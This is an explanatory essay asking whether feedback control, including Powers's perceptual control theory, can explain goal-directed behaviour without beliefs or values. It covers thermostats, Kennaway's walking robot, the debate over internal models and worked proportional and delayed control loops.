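# Whether control theory can explain goal-directed behaviour without beliefs or values

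## Feedback loops, beliefs and utilities: what the question asks

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to hold a quantity at a chosen level despite influences that would change it. Its basic device is the feedback controller, which measures the quantity, compares the measurement with the chosen level and acts on the difference. Thermostats, cruise controls and the governors of steam engines all work this way. Since the 1940s, several scientists have proposed that animals and people do too. On this view, a driver who keeps to 65 miles per hour is doing roughly what a cruise control does.

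Most people, including most philosophers and economists, instead explain such conduct by what a person believes and wants, which decision theory represents as probabilities and utilities. A thermostat appears to need neither beliefs nor wants, yet it reliably brings a room to the set temperature. The dispute is about how much of the goal-directed behaviour of animals and people can be explained in the same way as the thermostat's.

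### Once round a thermostat

A thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room that is at 18 °C. The room's temperature is the controlled variable, the quantity that the loop keeps near a set level. A sensor turns it into a signal inside the device, which psychologists who use control theory call the perception. The term doesn't imply consciousness, and the signal can simply be a voltage. The dial sets the reference, the level at which the controller holds the perception. A comparator subtracts the perception from the reference, and the resulting error of 2 degrees drives the output, which is heat from the radiator. As the room warms, the perception rises and the error shrinks.

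Other things also act on the room, such as an open window or sunshine. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, gives the example of people coming and going, since each gives off heat. Any influence on the controlled variable other than the controller's own output is a disturbance.

The feedback in such a loop is negative, meaning that error produces output that reduces the error. Ashby (1952) pointed out in *Design for a Brain* that reversing the connection of a single part will probably make a stable thermostat unstable. An example would be a thermostat that ran the heater harder as the room grew hotter.

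A domestic thermostat often just switches the heating on and off, and many settle into a small regular swing around the set level. The arithmetic is simpler for a controller whose output is proportional to the error. Marken describes one with a pair of equations, which in their simplest form come to this:

output = gain × (reference − perception)

perception = effect of the output + effect of the disturbance

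Gain is the amount of output per unit of error. Suppose the target is 20 °C, the room would settle at 10 °C without heating, and each degree of error produces enough heat to warm it by 9 degrees. The room then settles at 19 °C, where an error of 1 degree adds 9 degrees to the original 10. If a window is then opened, so that the unheated room would settle at 5 °C, the heated room settles at 18.5 °C, where an error of 1.5 degrees adds 13.5 degrees. A disturbance of 5 degrees has changed the room's temperature by half a degree.

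Nothing in the device measures the window. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter from a book on perceptual control, makes the same observation about a cruise control, which cannot detect a hill, a headwind, a newly attached trailer or a tyre losing air. It senses only the car's speed, but it still holds that speed. This is the main reason to think that a controller can reach a goal without beliefs about the world.

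### Belief, desire and expected utility

When a woman takes an umbrella on a walk, we ordinarily explain it by saying that she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. McGinn uses an umbrella example in *Belief, Desire, and Action* to show why the explanation needs both the belief and the desire. Wanting to stay dry will not lead her to take an umbrella unless she believes umbrellas keep people dry, and that belief will not lead her to take one if she wants to get wet.

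The philosopher Donald Davidson gave this idea an influential form in 1963. According to the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, he held that an agent's reason combines a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind with a belief that the action in question is of that kind, and that such pairs cause the actions they explain. Philosophers call the general view Humean, after David Hume. *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009) gives a version in which a bodily movement is an action only if it is caused by the agent's desire that things be a certain way and her belief that the movement has some suitable chance of making them so. Any other movement merely happens to her. On that strict reading, a loop that steadied her hand without any such belief would not produce actions.

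Decision theory puts numbers on the two halves. It sorts a choice into acts, states of the world that the agent cannot be sure of, and outcomes that depend on both. The course text *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents the strength of a belief by a credence, a number from 0 to 1 that behaves as a probability, and the strength of a desire by a utility, which may be any number, positive or negative. If act A leads to outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in states S₁ to Sₙ, its expected utility is

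EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

where Cr is the agent's credence and U her utility. "Expected" is a term from probability theory and means only that the sum is an average weighted by probability. The agent need not expect to receive that amount, and often cannot.

The umbrella again makes a convenient case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the subject with someone who would rather not carry an umbrella in the sun but would rather have one in the rain. Give her a credence of 0.4 in rain and some utilities that fit those preferences:

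| | Rain (0.4) | No rain (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | fairly dry (6) | dry, with something to carry (8) |
| Leave it at home | soaked (0) | dry, hands free (10) |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it has 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so she should take it. If the forecast improves and her credence in rain falls to 0.1, the figures become 7.8 and 9, and she should leave it. If her credence stays at 0.4 but she minds a soaking much less and rates it at 5 instead of 0, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella rises to 8, and she should again leave it. Changing either her belief or her desire can therefore reverse the choice while the other stays fixed.

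The proportional thermostat uses one quantity, the error, while this calculation uses two kinds of quantity. The calculation also covers outcomes that have not happened, most of which never will, whereas the thermostat's error is the difference between two signals currently in the device.

Expected utility is primarily a standard for choosing well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the orthodox theory as an account of what an agent should prefer under uncertainty, and the theory's defenders rest much of their case on axioms about consistent preference. Economists and psychologists also use the formula to predict what people and animals will do. This descriptive use is the one that competes with the feedback loop.

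### Purpose without a cause in the future

Feedback entered the study of behaviour partly to address an old problem about purpose. If a man walks down the street to post a letter, the posting seems to explain the walking. But the posting comes later, and may never happen if he loses the letter on the way. A scientist who accepts that causes come before their effects therefore cannot treat the posting as the cause of the walking.

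Behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, had already discarded much of the field's usual vocabulary. Watson's *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views It* (1913) proposed a psychology that would never use terms such as consciousness, mental states or mind, and would work with stimulus, response and habit. "Purpose" was not among the terms he listed, but a science of stimulus and response had little need for it.

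Thirty years later Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to bring it back. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts that Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been building a wartime device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist, contributed the comparison with living bodies.

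"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, however orderly its movement, because there is no final condition towards which it moves. The paper calls purposeful behaviour teleological (from the Greek word for an end) when it is controlled by the error, the difference between the object's state at a given moment and the goal state. According to the paper, teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it to imply a cause later than its effect. Error-controlled behaviour doesn't imply this, because the error exists at the time of the action.

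Rosenblueth and colleagues' physiological evidence was an analogy. A machine that overcorrects will swing past its goal, get a stronger signal in the other direction and swing back further. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand similarly swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The likeness is striking, but by itself it supports a claim about guiding a hand and does not explain why the patient wanted a drink.

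Marken, a perceptual control theorist, thinks the 1943 test of purpose is too weak. He argues that an action is purposeful when it varies as needed to cancel disturbances, and he borrows an illustration from William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, but the filings stop against a card placed in their way, while Romeo finds a route round a wall. The criticism is fair when applied to the broad definition, under which behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as aimed at a goal. It applies much less to the narrower class of behaviour controlled by an error, because such behaviour will vary with whatever produces the error.

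Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave a strictly mechanistic account of goal-seeking. In *Design for a Brain*, he ruled out explaining an animal's act by the advantage it would later bring. He held that an animal or a machine does what its physical and chemical state at that moment makes it do. He still described thermostats and radar-controlled searchlights as "goal-seeking", because their deviation from a resting state partly controls them. He argued that an automatic anti-aircraft gun that corrects its aim by radar echoes from the target and from its own bursting shells would behave just like a gun with a human crew.

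B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of the next generation, still rejected goals and purposes as causes in a 1953 book now available online (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). In his account, the man walks to the postbox because of what followed similar walks in the past. Saying that his purpose is to post a letter names some of the variables that control the walking, and the man himself may be wrong about them. Skinner thus placed the cause in the organism's history, whereas the feedback theorists placed it in the present error.

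The thermostat example doesn't explain where the reference comes from. Someone sets the dial, and that person has reasons. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) traces how behaviourism, cybernetics and evolutionary biology have modelled the purposes of living things on those of artefacts, even though artefacts get their purposes from outside and organisms seem to have theirs from within. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* illustrates the difference with driving. A cruise control has buttons that reset its speed, but a driver has none, so a driver who is asked to slow down may well speed up. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, placed the references of living things inside the organism, in a hierarchy of loops. The two sides dispute, among other things, whether a reference that originates this way is a value under another name.

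### Three questions in one

Explaining behaviour "without appeal to beliefs or values" could mean several things, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different questions.

The question about mechanism is whether the system contains parts that work as beliefs or utilities. A belief here is a state that represents how things are and can be wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately set such questions aside. They separated the behaviouristic study of an object, which relates its output to its input, from the functional study of its internal organisation, and defined purpose by the former. But their own examples show why internal organisation matters. An amoeba follows a source wherever it goes, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and something in the cat must account for the difference. To find out what, one would have to examine the inside of the cat,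 or at least work out what any system with that behaviour must contain.

A second issue is whether a description that mentioned only signals, references and errors would miss anything true and important about the woman with the umbrella, even if the mechanism were feedback loops throughout. It might miss what her walk has in common with other things she would have done on hearing the same forecast, such as calling a taxi or staying in. Or it might miss nothing, if "she believes it will rain" is shorthand for facts that one can state in other words. Studying the mechanism further won't settle this, because both sides can agree on how it works.

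Whether a feedback model predicts the same behaviour as well as an expected utility model does is a separate, empirical question. The two models suit different kinds of prediction. Someone who knows a cruise control's reference speed can predict closely how long a journey will take, but cannot predict how much fuel it will use without also knowing the hills and the wind. An expected utility model predicts which option an agent will choose, and how that choice will change with the odds or the payoffs.

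The answers can differ. An observer could predict a thermostat quite well by giving it a utility function that peaks at 20 °C, although no part of the device computes utilities. An economist who treats utilities as a summary of choices can therefore accept that the brain contains none of them without revising that view. Likewise, a feedback model might predict a movement to the millimetre even though one of the signals in the loop can properly be called a belief.

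On mechanism, Powers and other perceptual control theorists hold that perception, reference and error are enough to explain much of behaviour. Their opponents on this question come largely from within control theory. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it keeps the result within the goal set whatever the disturbance, and they argue that the best regulators must be models of what they regulate. The dispute over description is mainly philosophical. Skinner thought talk of goals was shorthand, while Daniel Dennett holds that descriptions in terms of belief and desire pick out real patterns that a purely physical account would leave out. On prediction, control theorists disagree with economists and others who model choice by expected utility, and with the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, who maintain that people's beliefs about their own abilities help determine how hard they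 try.

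## How a controller reaches its goal without a model of the world

A cruise control holds a car's speed on a hill that it cannot detect. Richard Kennaway of the University of East Anglia, who has simulated robots built on Powers's principles, concludes from such devices that control does not require models or predictions. He thinks that nearly everyone who first meets a control system wrongly assumes that it must contain a model of the process it controls, measure or predict the disturbances, and work out from these what its actions will do. He accepts that engineers can build controllers that use models and predictions, and that some do.

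Whether Kennaway is right depends on what counts as a model, and he takes his definition from engineering. A controller contains a model if it has signals designed to relate to each other as the corresponding properties of the outside world do. Textbook diagrams of model-based controllers include a block that takes the same inputs as the real process and calculates nearly the same outputs. A thermostat has no such block. It has a rule for turning an error into an output, and in Kennaway's view that rule is what the thermostat does and doesn't describe anything else.

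One thought experiment puts a person inside a device that controls a car's speed. The person sits in a sealed cell with a knob and a dial that has a needle and a red mark, and turns the knob by an amount proportional to the distance between the needle and the mark. The person could do this well without ever learning that the needle shows the speed of a car.

The lack of a model also shows in how these devices fail. In one of Kennaway's exercises, a thermostat turns the heating on at 20 °C and off at 21 °C. A candle beside it keeps its sensor 5 degrees warmer than the room, so the thermostat holds the sensor between 20 and 21 °C while the room stays between 15 and 16 °C. A person who believed the candle was there would allow for its heat, but nothing in the thermostat could represent a candle.

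### A robot that climbs stairs it cannot sense

*Control of a multi-legged robot based on hierarchical PCT* (Kennaway, 1999) applies the approach to a simulated robot, Archy, which is harder to control than a room. Archy has six legs and is shaped roughly like a stick insect. Each of its 18 joint movements has a controller that senses how fast the joint is turning and applies a torque. Six more controllers control the body's height, its forward and sideways position, its heading, and its tilt in two directions. Their outputs move the joints only by setting the joint controllers' references, through a fixed table of ones, zeros and minus ones. For instance, if the body is too low, the height controller's output swings all six shoulders downwards and opens all six elbows.

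A front elbow receives signals from five of the body controllers at once, and no part of the robot computes how those signals will interact. Each controller cancels the side effects of the others as it would cancel a push from outside. When Kennaway applied a downward force to the body, the legs pushed up harder and the body stayed where it was. When he switched off the height controller, the robot dropped to the ground. It could still control its posture after losing legs, though less well, as long as it had enough left to balance on. Although it had no sensor for stairs, it also walked up and down a staircase to reach a landmark, because it happened to lift its feet high enough.

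Kennaway says that a later six-legged version has 44 proportional controllers. The robot finds food by comparing the scent at its antennae, and it has no information about the ground ahead. He reports that people who watch it go round the side of a hill to a piece of food still tend to think that it planned the route.

A design can work better in simulation than it would in a physical robot. In the simulation of Archy, the feet moved instantly to their new positions when it walked, and Kennaway wrote that only a physical robot could settle whether the method works. *Achieving natural behavior in a robot using neurally inspired hierarchical perceptual control* (Barter and Yin, 2021) has since described a four-legged robot that walks over uneven ground using a hierarchy of simple feedback loops, with no internal models of this kind and no training.

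Kennaway slightly overstated his case in his 1999 paper when he denied that the robot Archy had a model even of itself. He later accepted that it has a limited one. It calculates the position of its feet from its joint angles and limb lengths, and by his own definition this is a model of its geometry. But it has no model of the ground, the wind or its own weight, which one would expect a walking machine to need.

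### The loop worked through

Another of Kennaway's exercises shows exactly how well a proportional controller can do. The controller and its surroundings obey

o = c × (r − p)

dp/dt = k × o + d

where o is the output, r the reference, p the perception, c the gain, d the disturbance, and k the effect of each unit of output. In the heated room of the earlier example, output determined where the temperature settled. Here it determines how fast the perception changes.

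A fish keeping its place beside a rock in a stream can illustrate this, though real fish may do it differently. Let p be the fish's distance downstream of the rock in metres, with a reference of 0. The output is the fish's swimming effort, which is negative when it swims upstream, and d is the speed of the current. In this example, k = 0.5 and c = 4.

Putting the first equation into the second gives dp/dt = kc(r − p) + d. In still water d is 0, so the error shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, and after t seconds it is

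error = starting error × e^(−kct)

The time constant, which is the time the error takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value, is 1/(kc), or 0.5 seconds. A fish that starts 1 metre from the rock is 37 centimetres away after 0.5 seconds, 14 centimetres away after 1 second and 5 centimetres away after 1.5 seconds.

If the current runs at 1 metre a second (d = 1), the fish stops drifting when dp/dt = 0, at p = r + d/(kc), which is half a metre downstream of the rock. There the error of −0.5 produces an output of −2, which moves the fish upstream through the water at the speed of the current. The fish cannot stay any closer to the rock, because under this rule only an error produces effort. A steadily moving reference leaves a similar gap. In still water, a fish following a shoal that swims at 1 metre a second would trail half a metre behind its intended place.

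An animal built like this could therefore stay near its goal without sensing the current, if it could tolerate being slightly out of place. Doubling the gain would halve both the offset and the time constant.

### Storing the error

Engineers noticed the offset early. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, they first removed it by adding a constant to the output, which someone adjusted by hand, and then found a way to make the adjustment automatic. The controller accumulates its error over time and adds the running total to its output:

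o = c × (r − p) + z

dz/dt = a × (r − p)

The stored term z keeps changing while there is any error, so the loop can settle only when the error is zero, leaving no offset. The output then comes from z alone and must cancel the current, so kz + d = 0 and z = −d/k = −2. With a = 2, a fish that is at the rock when the current starts drifts 37 centimetres downstream in the first second, then returns to within 15 centimetres of the rock after three seconds and 3 centimetres after five.

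Most industrial control works much this way. A PID controller acts on the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2020) cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper-making, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID feedback.

The stored term lets an animal use a simple form of memory in place of a sense organ for the current. This term, z, records how much effort has been needed, but nothing in the fish distinguishes the possible reasons, so z is not simply an estimate of the current. The current brings z to −2, but z would also settle at −2 in still water if the reference moved upstream at 1 metre a second. If the fish tired, so that k fell to 0.25, the same current would bring z to −4. Even so, z behaves a little like a belief that can go out of date. If the current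 suddenly stops, z is still −2 and carries the fish upstream until new errors cancel it.

### What a delay does

So far we have assumed that the fish reacts instantly, but nerves take time to carry signals. If the fish acts on where it was τ seconds ago, then o(t) = c × (r − p(t − τ)). A high gain can now make the fish overshoot, because it keeps correcting an error it has already removed.

The limit is the delay at which the fish swings steadily from one side of its resting place to the other. This requires the correction to arrive exactly a quarter of a cycle late. The error's rate of change is now −kc times its value τ seconds earlier, which allows a steady swing only with a period of 2π/(kc). The limit is a quarter of that period, π/(2kc), or about 0.79 seconds here. Swings die out with a shorter delay and grow with a longer one.

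*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the same boundary for a loop with kc = 1, and a second boundary at a delay of 1/e, or about 0.37, below which the error shrinks steadily without swinging. For the fish, this second boundary is 0.18 seconds.

An animal with slow nerves therefore cannot remove its offset by raising its gain indefinitely. If its delay is 0.1 seconds, kc can be at most about 3.7 without making it swing, so a current of 1 metre a second leaves it at least 27 centimetres out of place. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the offset is at least 54 centimetres. Storing the error would remove the offset, but the stored term also acts on late information and must build up slowly enough to keep the loop stable.

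A model becomes useful when measurements are delayed. The Smith predictor calculates what the process should be doing now, then corrects its estimate when the delayed measurement arrives. Kennaway agrees that it contains a model. People also have delays in their eyes and muscles, and whether they use a model to handle them is a question for experiments on movement.

Prediction can also help when a controller can push in only one direction. One of Kennaway's critics imagined a thermostat with a heater but no cooling, in a room that a party will soon make 10 degrees too hot. If the penalty is the square of the error, letting the room run 2 degrees cold beforehand and 8 degrees hot during the party gives a total of 4 + 64 = 68, while keeping it at the target until the guests arrive gives 100. Kennaway replied that a strip of metal and a pair of contacts are enough for a house. In the discussion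 of *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, he added that even a commercial device for precise temperature control needs only a self-tuning PID controller that senses nothing but temperature. This is a fair reply about thermostats, but the critic's arithmetic is still correct, and animals often have to prepare for things they can't correct later.

### What counts as a model

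Several of Kennaway's readers thought he had won the argument by defining "model" too narrowly, or by not really defining it. Vladimir Nesov asked what anyone would expect to observe differently if they accepted that a thermostat has no model. He said that even a rock is a model of the universe under a suitable interpretation. He also thought the word "corresponding" made Kennaway's definition vague. A thermostat's sensor reading corresponds to the temperature of the room, so it could count as a model.

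Kennaway conceded that one could call the thermostat's temperature reading a trivial model, with one variable and no structure. But a thermometer has the same model and doesn't control anything. The thermostat works because it has a rule for switching the heat on and off, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room. Kennaway later admitted that he had no concise formula for what counts as a model and offered examples instead, such as a keycard, which is not a model of the doors it opens.

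Nesov was right that the boundary is blurred, but his question about what to expect has an answer. A fish that could see a surge coming and had a model of its effects could start swimming before the surge displaced it, whereas the fish in the exercise can't respond until it has moved.

Silas Barta proposed a more exact criterion, that a controller has a model of its environment if and only if the two share mutual information. This means that someone who knew the controller's state could describe the environment in a shorter message. A thermostat easily meets this criterion because its sensor reading carries information about the room. Barta defended this broad use of the word "model" by pointing to computer models of aircraft. Such a model is physically a set of switches in a certain pattern, and it predicts nothing until a person interprets it, but people still call it a model.

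The aircraft example is a good objection to the view that a model has to make predictions by itself. It is a weaker objection to Kennaway's definition, because the quantities in the computer do relate to each other as the parts of the aircraft do. Kennaway replied that mutual information was a different concept, which already had a good name. If Barta wanted it to replace the engineers' concept of a model, Kennaway said, Barta would have to rebuild control theory around it and design controllers at least as good as the existing ones.

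The fish shows why Barta's criterion is too easy to meet. Under both rules its effort settles at −2 in a current of 1 metre a second, so an onlooker who knew k could work out the current's speed by watching it swim. The effort carries that information because the loop has cancelled the current, which it did without needing the information beforehand. Any controller that senses what it controls will pass Barta's test, so the claim that controllers need models becomes the claim that they need sensors. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes a similar complaint about theorems that supposedly prove the need for internal models. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, treat the model as an interpretation that an observer can always make when regulation succeeds.

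Barta and Kennaway agreed more than they appeared to in their exchange. Barta accepted what he took to be the substance of the claim, that a controller needs information about much less of its surroundings than people suppose.

### The designer's knowledge

Other readers accepted that the thermostat contains no model, but objected that its designer had to know that heating makes a room warmer. On this view, the thermostat succeeds by using the stored results of the designer's reasoning, so its success is not evidence that a goal can be reached without reasoning.

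To choose the gain in the worked loop, the designer must know the sign of k and roughly how large k and the delay could be, but needn't know k exactly or anything about the current. The sign matters because if c were −4 instead of 4, the error would multiply by about 2.7 every half second. If there is a delay τ, c must also stay below π/(2kτ). With a delay of half a second and k = 0.5, that limit is about 6.3, so a gain of 4 is safe. If k were 1, the limit would be about 3.1, and the same gain would send the fish into ever wider swings.

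Kennaway has never disputed that designers have models, but he argues that an installed controller works only by what the designer put into it, however the designer arrived at that. He says that calling the knowledge "implicit" in the device adds nothing, because "implicit" here is "indistinguishable from 'not'". He compares this to calling a hammer a model of a nail. Similarly, he says that natural selection explains how a reflex came to exist, but one has to examine the animal to find out how the reflex works.

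This seems right as an account of mechanism. The thermostat would run just the same if its designer had forgotten everything about heat. But the critics are right about why this gain and this sensor succeed where most would fail. Archy's history supports them. The robot at first sensed its tilt relative to gravity, and it couldn't climb stairs. Kennaway saw that a body of that shape has to lie roughly parallel to the staircase, so he made the robot sense its tilt relative to the plane of its feet instead. He also set the gains himself, first by physical intuition and then by trial and error. The 1999 version of the robot couldn't have made these changes itself, because it had no means of adapting.

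Animals have no designer, but natural selection can tune an inherited reflex without anyone having a model. Skills are harder to explain this way. One critic, who helped to teach sailing, described how beginners either move the tiller too timidly and stay off course, or move it too much and swing back and forth. They improve as they see how the boat responds. In control terms, they are finding a workable gain for an unfamiliar k, and the process that finds it is inside the sailor. A sailor may need a model to learn to steer the boat, but not to steer it afterwards.

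Kennaway grants that people can make models, but he doubts that evolution built them into the basic working of the brain, because controllers can reach goals without models and those with models are usually more complicated. That conclusion doesn't follow from his exercise, in which a gain that works well without a delay fails with a delay of 0.79 seconds. Elsewhere he calls the presence of models in the brain an empirical matter, which is easier to defend.

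## Perceptual control theory as an account of all behaviour

William Powers was a control engineer who worked with feedback devices during and after the Second World War. In 1960 he and two colleagues published a general feedback theory of human behaviour, which he later developed in a book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. Powers (1973) summed up the theory there as "For human beings, behavior is the control of perception." On this view, a driver controls where she sees the car in its lane, not the movements of her hands. Her hands move as much as that requires, which differs from one journey to the next with the wind and the slope of the road.

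Powers started from homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps its temperature, salts and blood sugar within limits. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of a sugary meal. In control theory, the meal disturbs the glucose level, which the body was already controlling. A stimulus-response psychologist would instead call the meal a stimulus and the removal of glucose the body's response. Powers proposed that people control much of what they see, hear and feel in the same way that the body controls glucose.

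A control loop can hold steady only what its sensor measures, so an onlooker may not recognise what a person is controlling. In *Living in the Loop*, a handbook of perceptual control theory (PCT), Mansell, de Hullu and colleagues (2023) repeat a story by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela about a man who has always lived in a submarine. Someone on the radio congratulates him on avoiding the reefs. He replies that he knows of no reefs and was only steering by his instruments.

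### From a calf muscle to a principle

Powers explained complicated behaviour by arranging control loops in a hierarchy. A higher loop's output sets the reference of a lower one, and its perception combines the perceptions of the loops below it. Kennaway built his walking robot this way.

In his review of Powers's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of a driver on an icy road. At the bottom of the hierarchy, a loop controls the tension of a muscle in her calf, using sensors in the tendon and a comparison in the spinal cord. A loop that controls the position of her foot on the pedal sets the reference for that tension. A loop that controls the car's speed sets the reference for the foot's position, and one that controls the distance to the car in front sets the reference for speed. Above these, a loop that controls accident risk sets a longer distance when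 there is ice. A principle, such as never endangering one's passengers, could be above that loop.

Some invented figures show how two of these loops work together. A driver is following 30 metres behind another car, and both are travelling at 15 metres a second. When she sees ice, her reference distance rises to 60 metres. The distance loop lowers the speed reference by 0.1 metres a second for each metre of error, so an error of 30 metres lowers it from 15 to 12. (The 15 comes from a stored term of the kind that removed the fish's offset.) The speed loop eases off the accelerator, and the gap begins to widen by 3 metres a second. As the error shrinks, the speed reference rises again. If the speed loop works quickly, the gap is about 49 metres after 10 seconds and 56 metres after 20.

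The distance loop does not represent the pedal or the leg. If the road starts to climb, the speed loop presses the pedal further without any new signal from the distance loop.

Mansell and colleagues list eleven levels, applied here to the same drive:

| Level | What loops at this level control | On the icy road |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intensity | the strength of a sensory signal | tension in the calf |
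| 2. Sensation | a combination of intensities | pressure of the pedal on the foot |
| 3. Configuration | a pattern of sensations | position of the foot |
| 4. Transition | change in a perception | how fast the road goes by |
| 5. Event | a group of changes that forms a unit | a dab on the brake |
| 6. Relationship | how perceptions stand to each other | distance to the car in front |
| 7. Category | perceptions with shared properties | "an icy road" |
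| 8. Sequence | perceptions in a fixed order | ease off, brake, change down |
| 9. Program | a plan with branches | if the hill is icy, take the long way |
| 10. Principle | a rule that governs plans | never endanger passengers |
| 11. System concept | an idea that unites the rest | being a responsible parent |

The list has changed since 1973. *PCT and Beyond* (Moore, 2016) sets out Powers's original nine levels, which did not include events or categories and had sequences below relationships instead of above them.

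Some evidence for the lower levels comes from physiology. Electrically stimulating parts of a cat's midbrain puts the cat into postures, such as being ready to pounce, as one would expect if the current were setting a reference for posture. Powers also explained tremors as loops that have become unstable. He put the lowest loops at about ten swings a second, the second level at about three, as in Parkinson's disease, and the third at a slower rate still, as when a patient with cerebellar damage overshoots when reaching for a glass. These rates fit the expectation that higher levels have longer delays. In the simple delayed loop described earlier, a steady swing takes four times the delay, so ten swings a second would imply a delay of 25 milliseconds and three a second a delay of about 83. The anatomy fits less well, since Parkinsonian tremor usually comes from damage to the basal ganglia,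 as Alexander points out, whereas Powers placed his second level in the brainstem.

### References in place of values

The loop above explains why the driver keeps 60 metres back, and the loops below explain how she does it. References thus explain what most people would explain by values. The chain of reasons has to end somewhere, and Powers did not claim to know what sets the references at the top. But he thought that people inherit references for variables essential to life, such as body temperature and blood glucose. Mansell and colleagues add that people may also inherit references for pain and the smell of a predator.

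A reference specifies an amount, so too much is an error as well as too little. Alexander uses this to explain why rats eventually tire of sugar water. If a rat's reference is 10 millilitres a day, sugar water will reward it only up to that amount. A utility function with a peak at 10 millilitres would describe the rat equally well. However, separate references for sugar and warmth give no rate of exchange between the two, so they don't determine how much cold the rat will put up with for a drink.

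This becomes a problem when two loops have different references for the same variable, which Powers called conflict. One of the handbook's examples is a person on a balcony who wants to be near the edge for the view and far from it for safety. Let p be the distance from the edge in metres. One loop has a reference of 0 and the other a reference of 4, and both have a gain of 100:

o₁ = 100 × (0 − p)

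o₂ = 100 × (4 − p)

p = o₁ + o₂

The person ends up 1.99 metres from the edge, with one loop producing an output of −199 and the other 201. Neither loop reaches its goal, and nearly all of each loop's output goes into opposing the other. Doubling both gains doubles the outputs and moves the person by about half a centimetre. If neither loop can produce more than 100 units, both will be at their limit anywhere between about 1 and 3 metres. Their outputs then cancel, so a nudge will move the person freely within that range.

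This is a good model of some kinds of indecision. Someone who maximised expected utility might also compromise by standing 2 metres back, but would have no reason to strain.

The theory is vaguer about how conflicts end. According to Mansell and colleagues, they end when something changes at a higher level. A person who wants to go out for exercise but also to stay in and keep warm may see that both serve the principle of staying healthy, and go out in warmer clothes. A therapy called the Method of Levels is meant to encourage this. The therapist asks about the problem, and about pauses and smiles that may indicate a thought in the background. But the theory doesn't predict which reference will give way, or when, whereas expected utility theory predicts a choice given the utilities and probabilities.

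### Learning by random change

Powers thought that people acquire new loops, such as one for following cars, through reorganisation. When a variable essential to life departs from its inherited reference, this "intrinsic error" starts random changes in the learned hierarchy. These changes may alter what a loop perceives, how strongly it acts or which lower references it sets, and they continue until the error goes away. *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003) argued that the process must be very simple because it has to work in a newborn baby, who has no skills or knowledge to guide it.

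He took the bacterium *E. coli* as his model. It swims in a straight line and cannot steer, but from time to time it tumbles and sets off in a new, random direction. It can sense whether the concentration of a nutrient is rising or falling as it swims, and it tumbles later if the concentration is rising and sooner if it is falling. Suppose, to simplify, that the bacterium can swim only up or down the gradient, that each tumble makes either direction equally likely, and that upward runs last 3 seconds and downward runs 1 second. It will then move up the gradient at half the speed of a bacterium that could steer.

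Powers wrote a program in which people move a dot towards a target by pressing a key that gives the dot a random new direction. He reported that, on average, they reach the target at least half as fast as they would by steering. In an earlier study of a similar task, Marken and Powers found efficiencies of up to 70%. Powers also used the method to solve sets of equations with as many as 50 variables, though it became slower as the number of variables increased.

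These results establish that random changes can produce orderly progress when a signal shows immediately whether things are improving. Animals often lack such a signal. Food may relieve hunger long after the actions that obtained it, and an unrelated change made in the meantime could survive instead. Mansell and colleagues report that Powers regarded reorganisation as the part of his theory with the least experimental support, and accepted that it might be more efficient than pure chance.

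Powers contrasted his account with reinforcement, which he thought could not explain why water fails to reward a hungry animal. This is a little unfair to Skinner, who treated deprivation as one of the causes of behaviour. But Powers offers a reason why deprivation matters: food removes the error that was causing reorganisation. He wrote of a "value system" in which "intrinsic error is bad, and lack of intrinsic error is good". His theory therefore contains something like a value, but no probabilities and no comparison of possible outcomes.

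### The test for the controlled variable

Powers and Marken think that psychologists should find out what a person is controlling before they ask what causes the person's actions. Their method is the test for the controlled variable, which goes as follows:

1. Guess which variable the person is controlling.
2. Disturb it, gently enough that the person could still control it.
3. Work out how far it would move if nobody were controlling it.
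4. Compare this with how far it actually moves.
5. If it moves about as far as expected, reject the guess and try another. If it moves much less, look for the action that is opposing the disturbance, and check that control fails when the person can't perceive the variable.

In one demonstration, an experimenter and a volunteer each hold one end of a pair of equal rubber bands knotted together, and the volunteer keeps the knot over a mark on the table. When the experimenter pulls, the volunteer pulls back by the same amount. The volunteer could be controlling the position of the knot or copying the experimenter's hand in reverse, since both would keep the knot still. To find out which, the experimenter ties a third band to the knot and pulls on that. If the volunteer were copying the hand, the knot would now move, but it stays over the mark. The volunteer still keeps the knot in place when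 a screen hides everything else.

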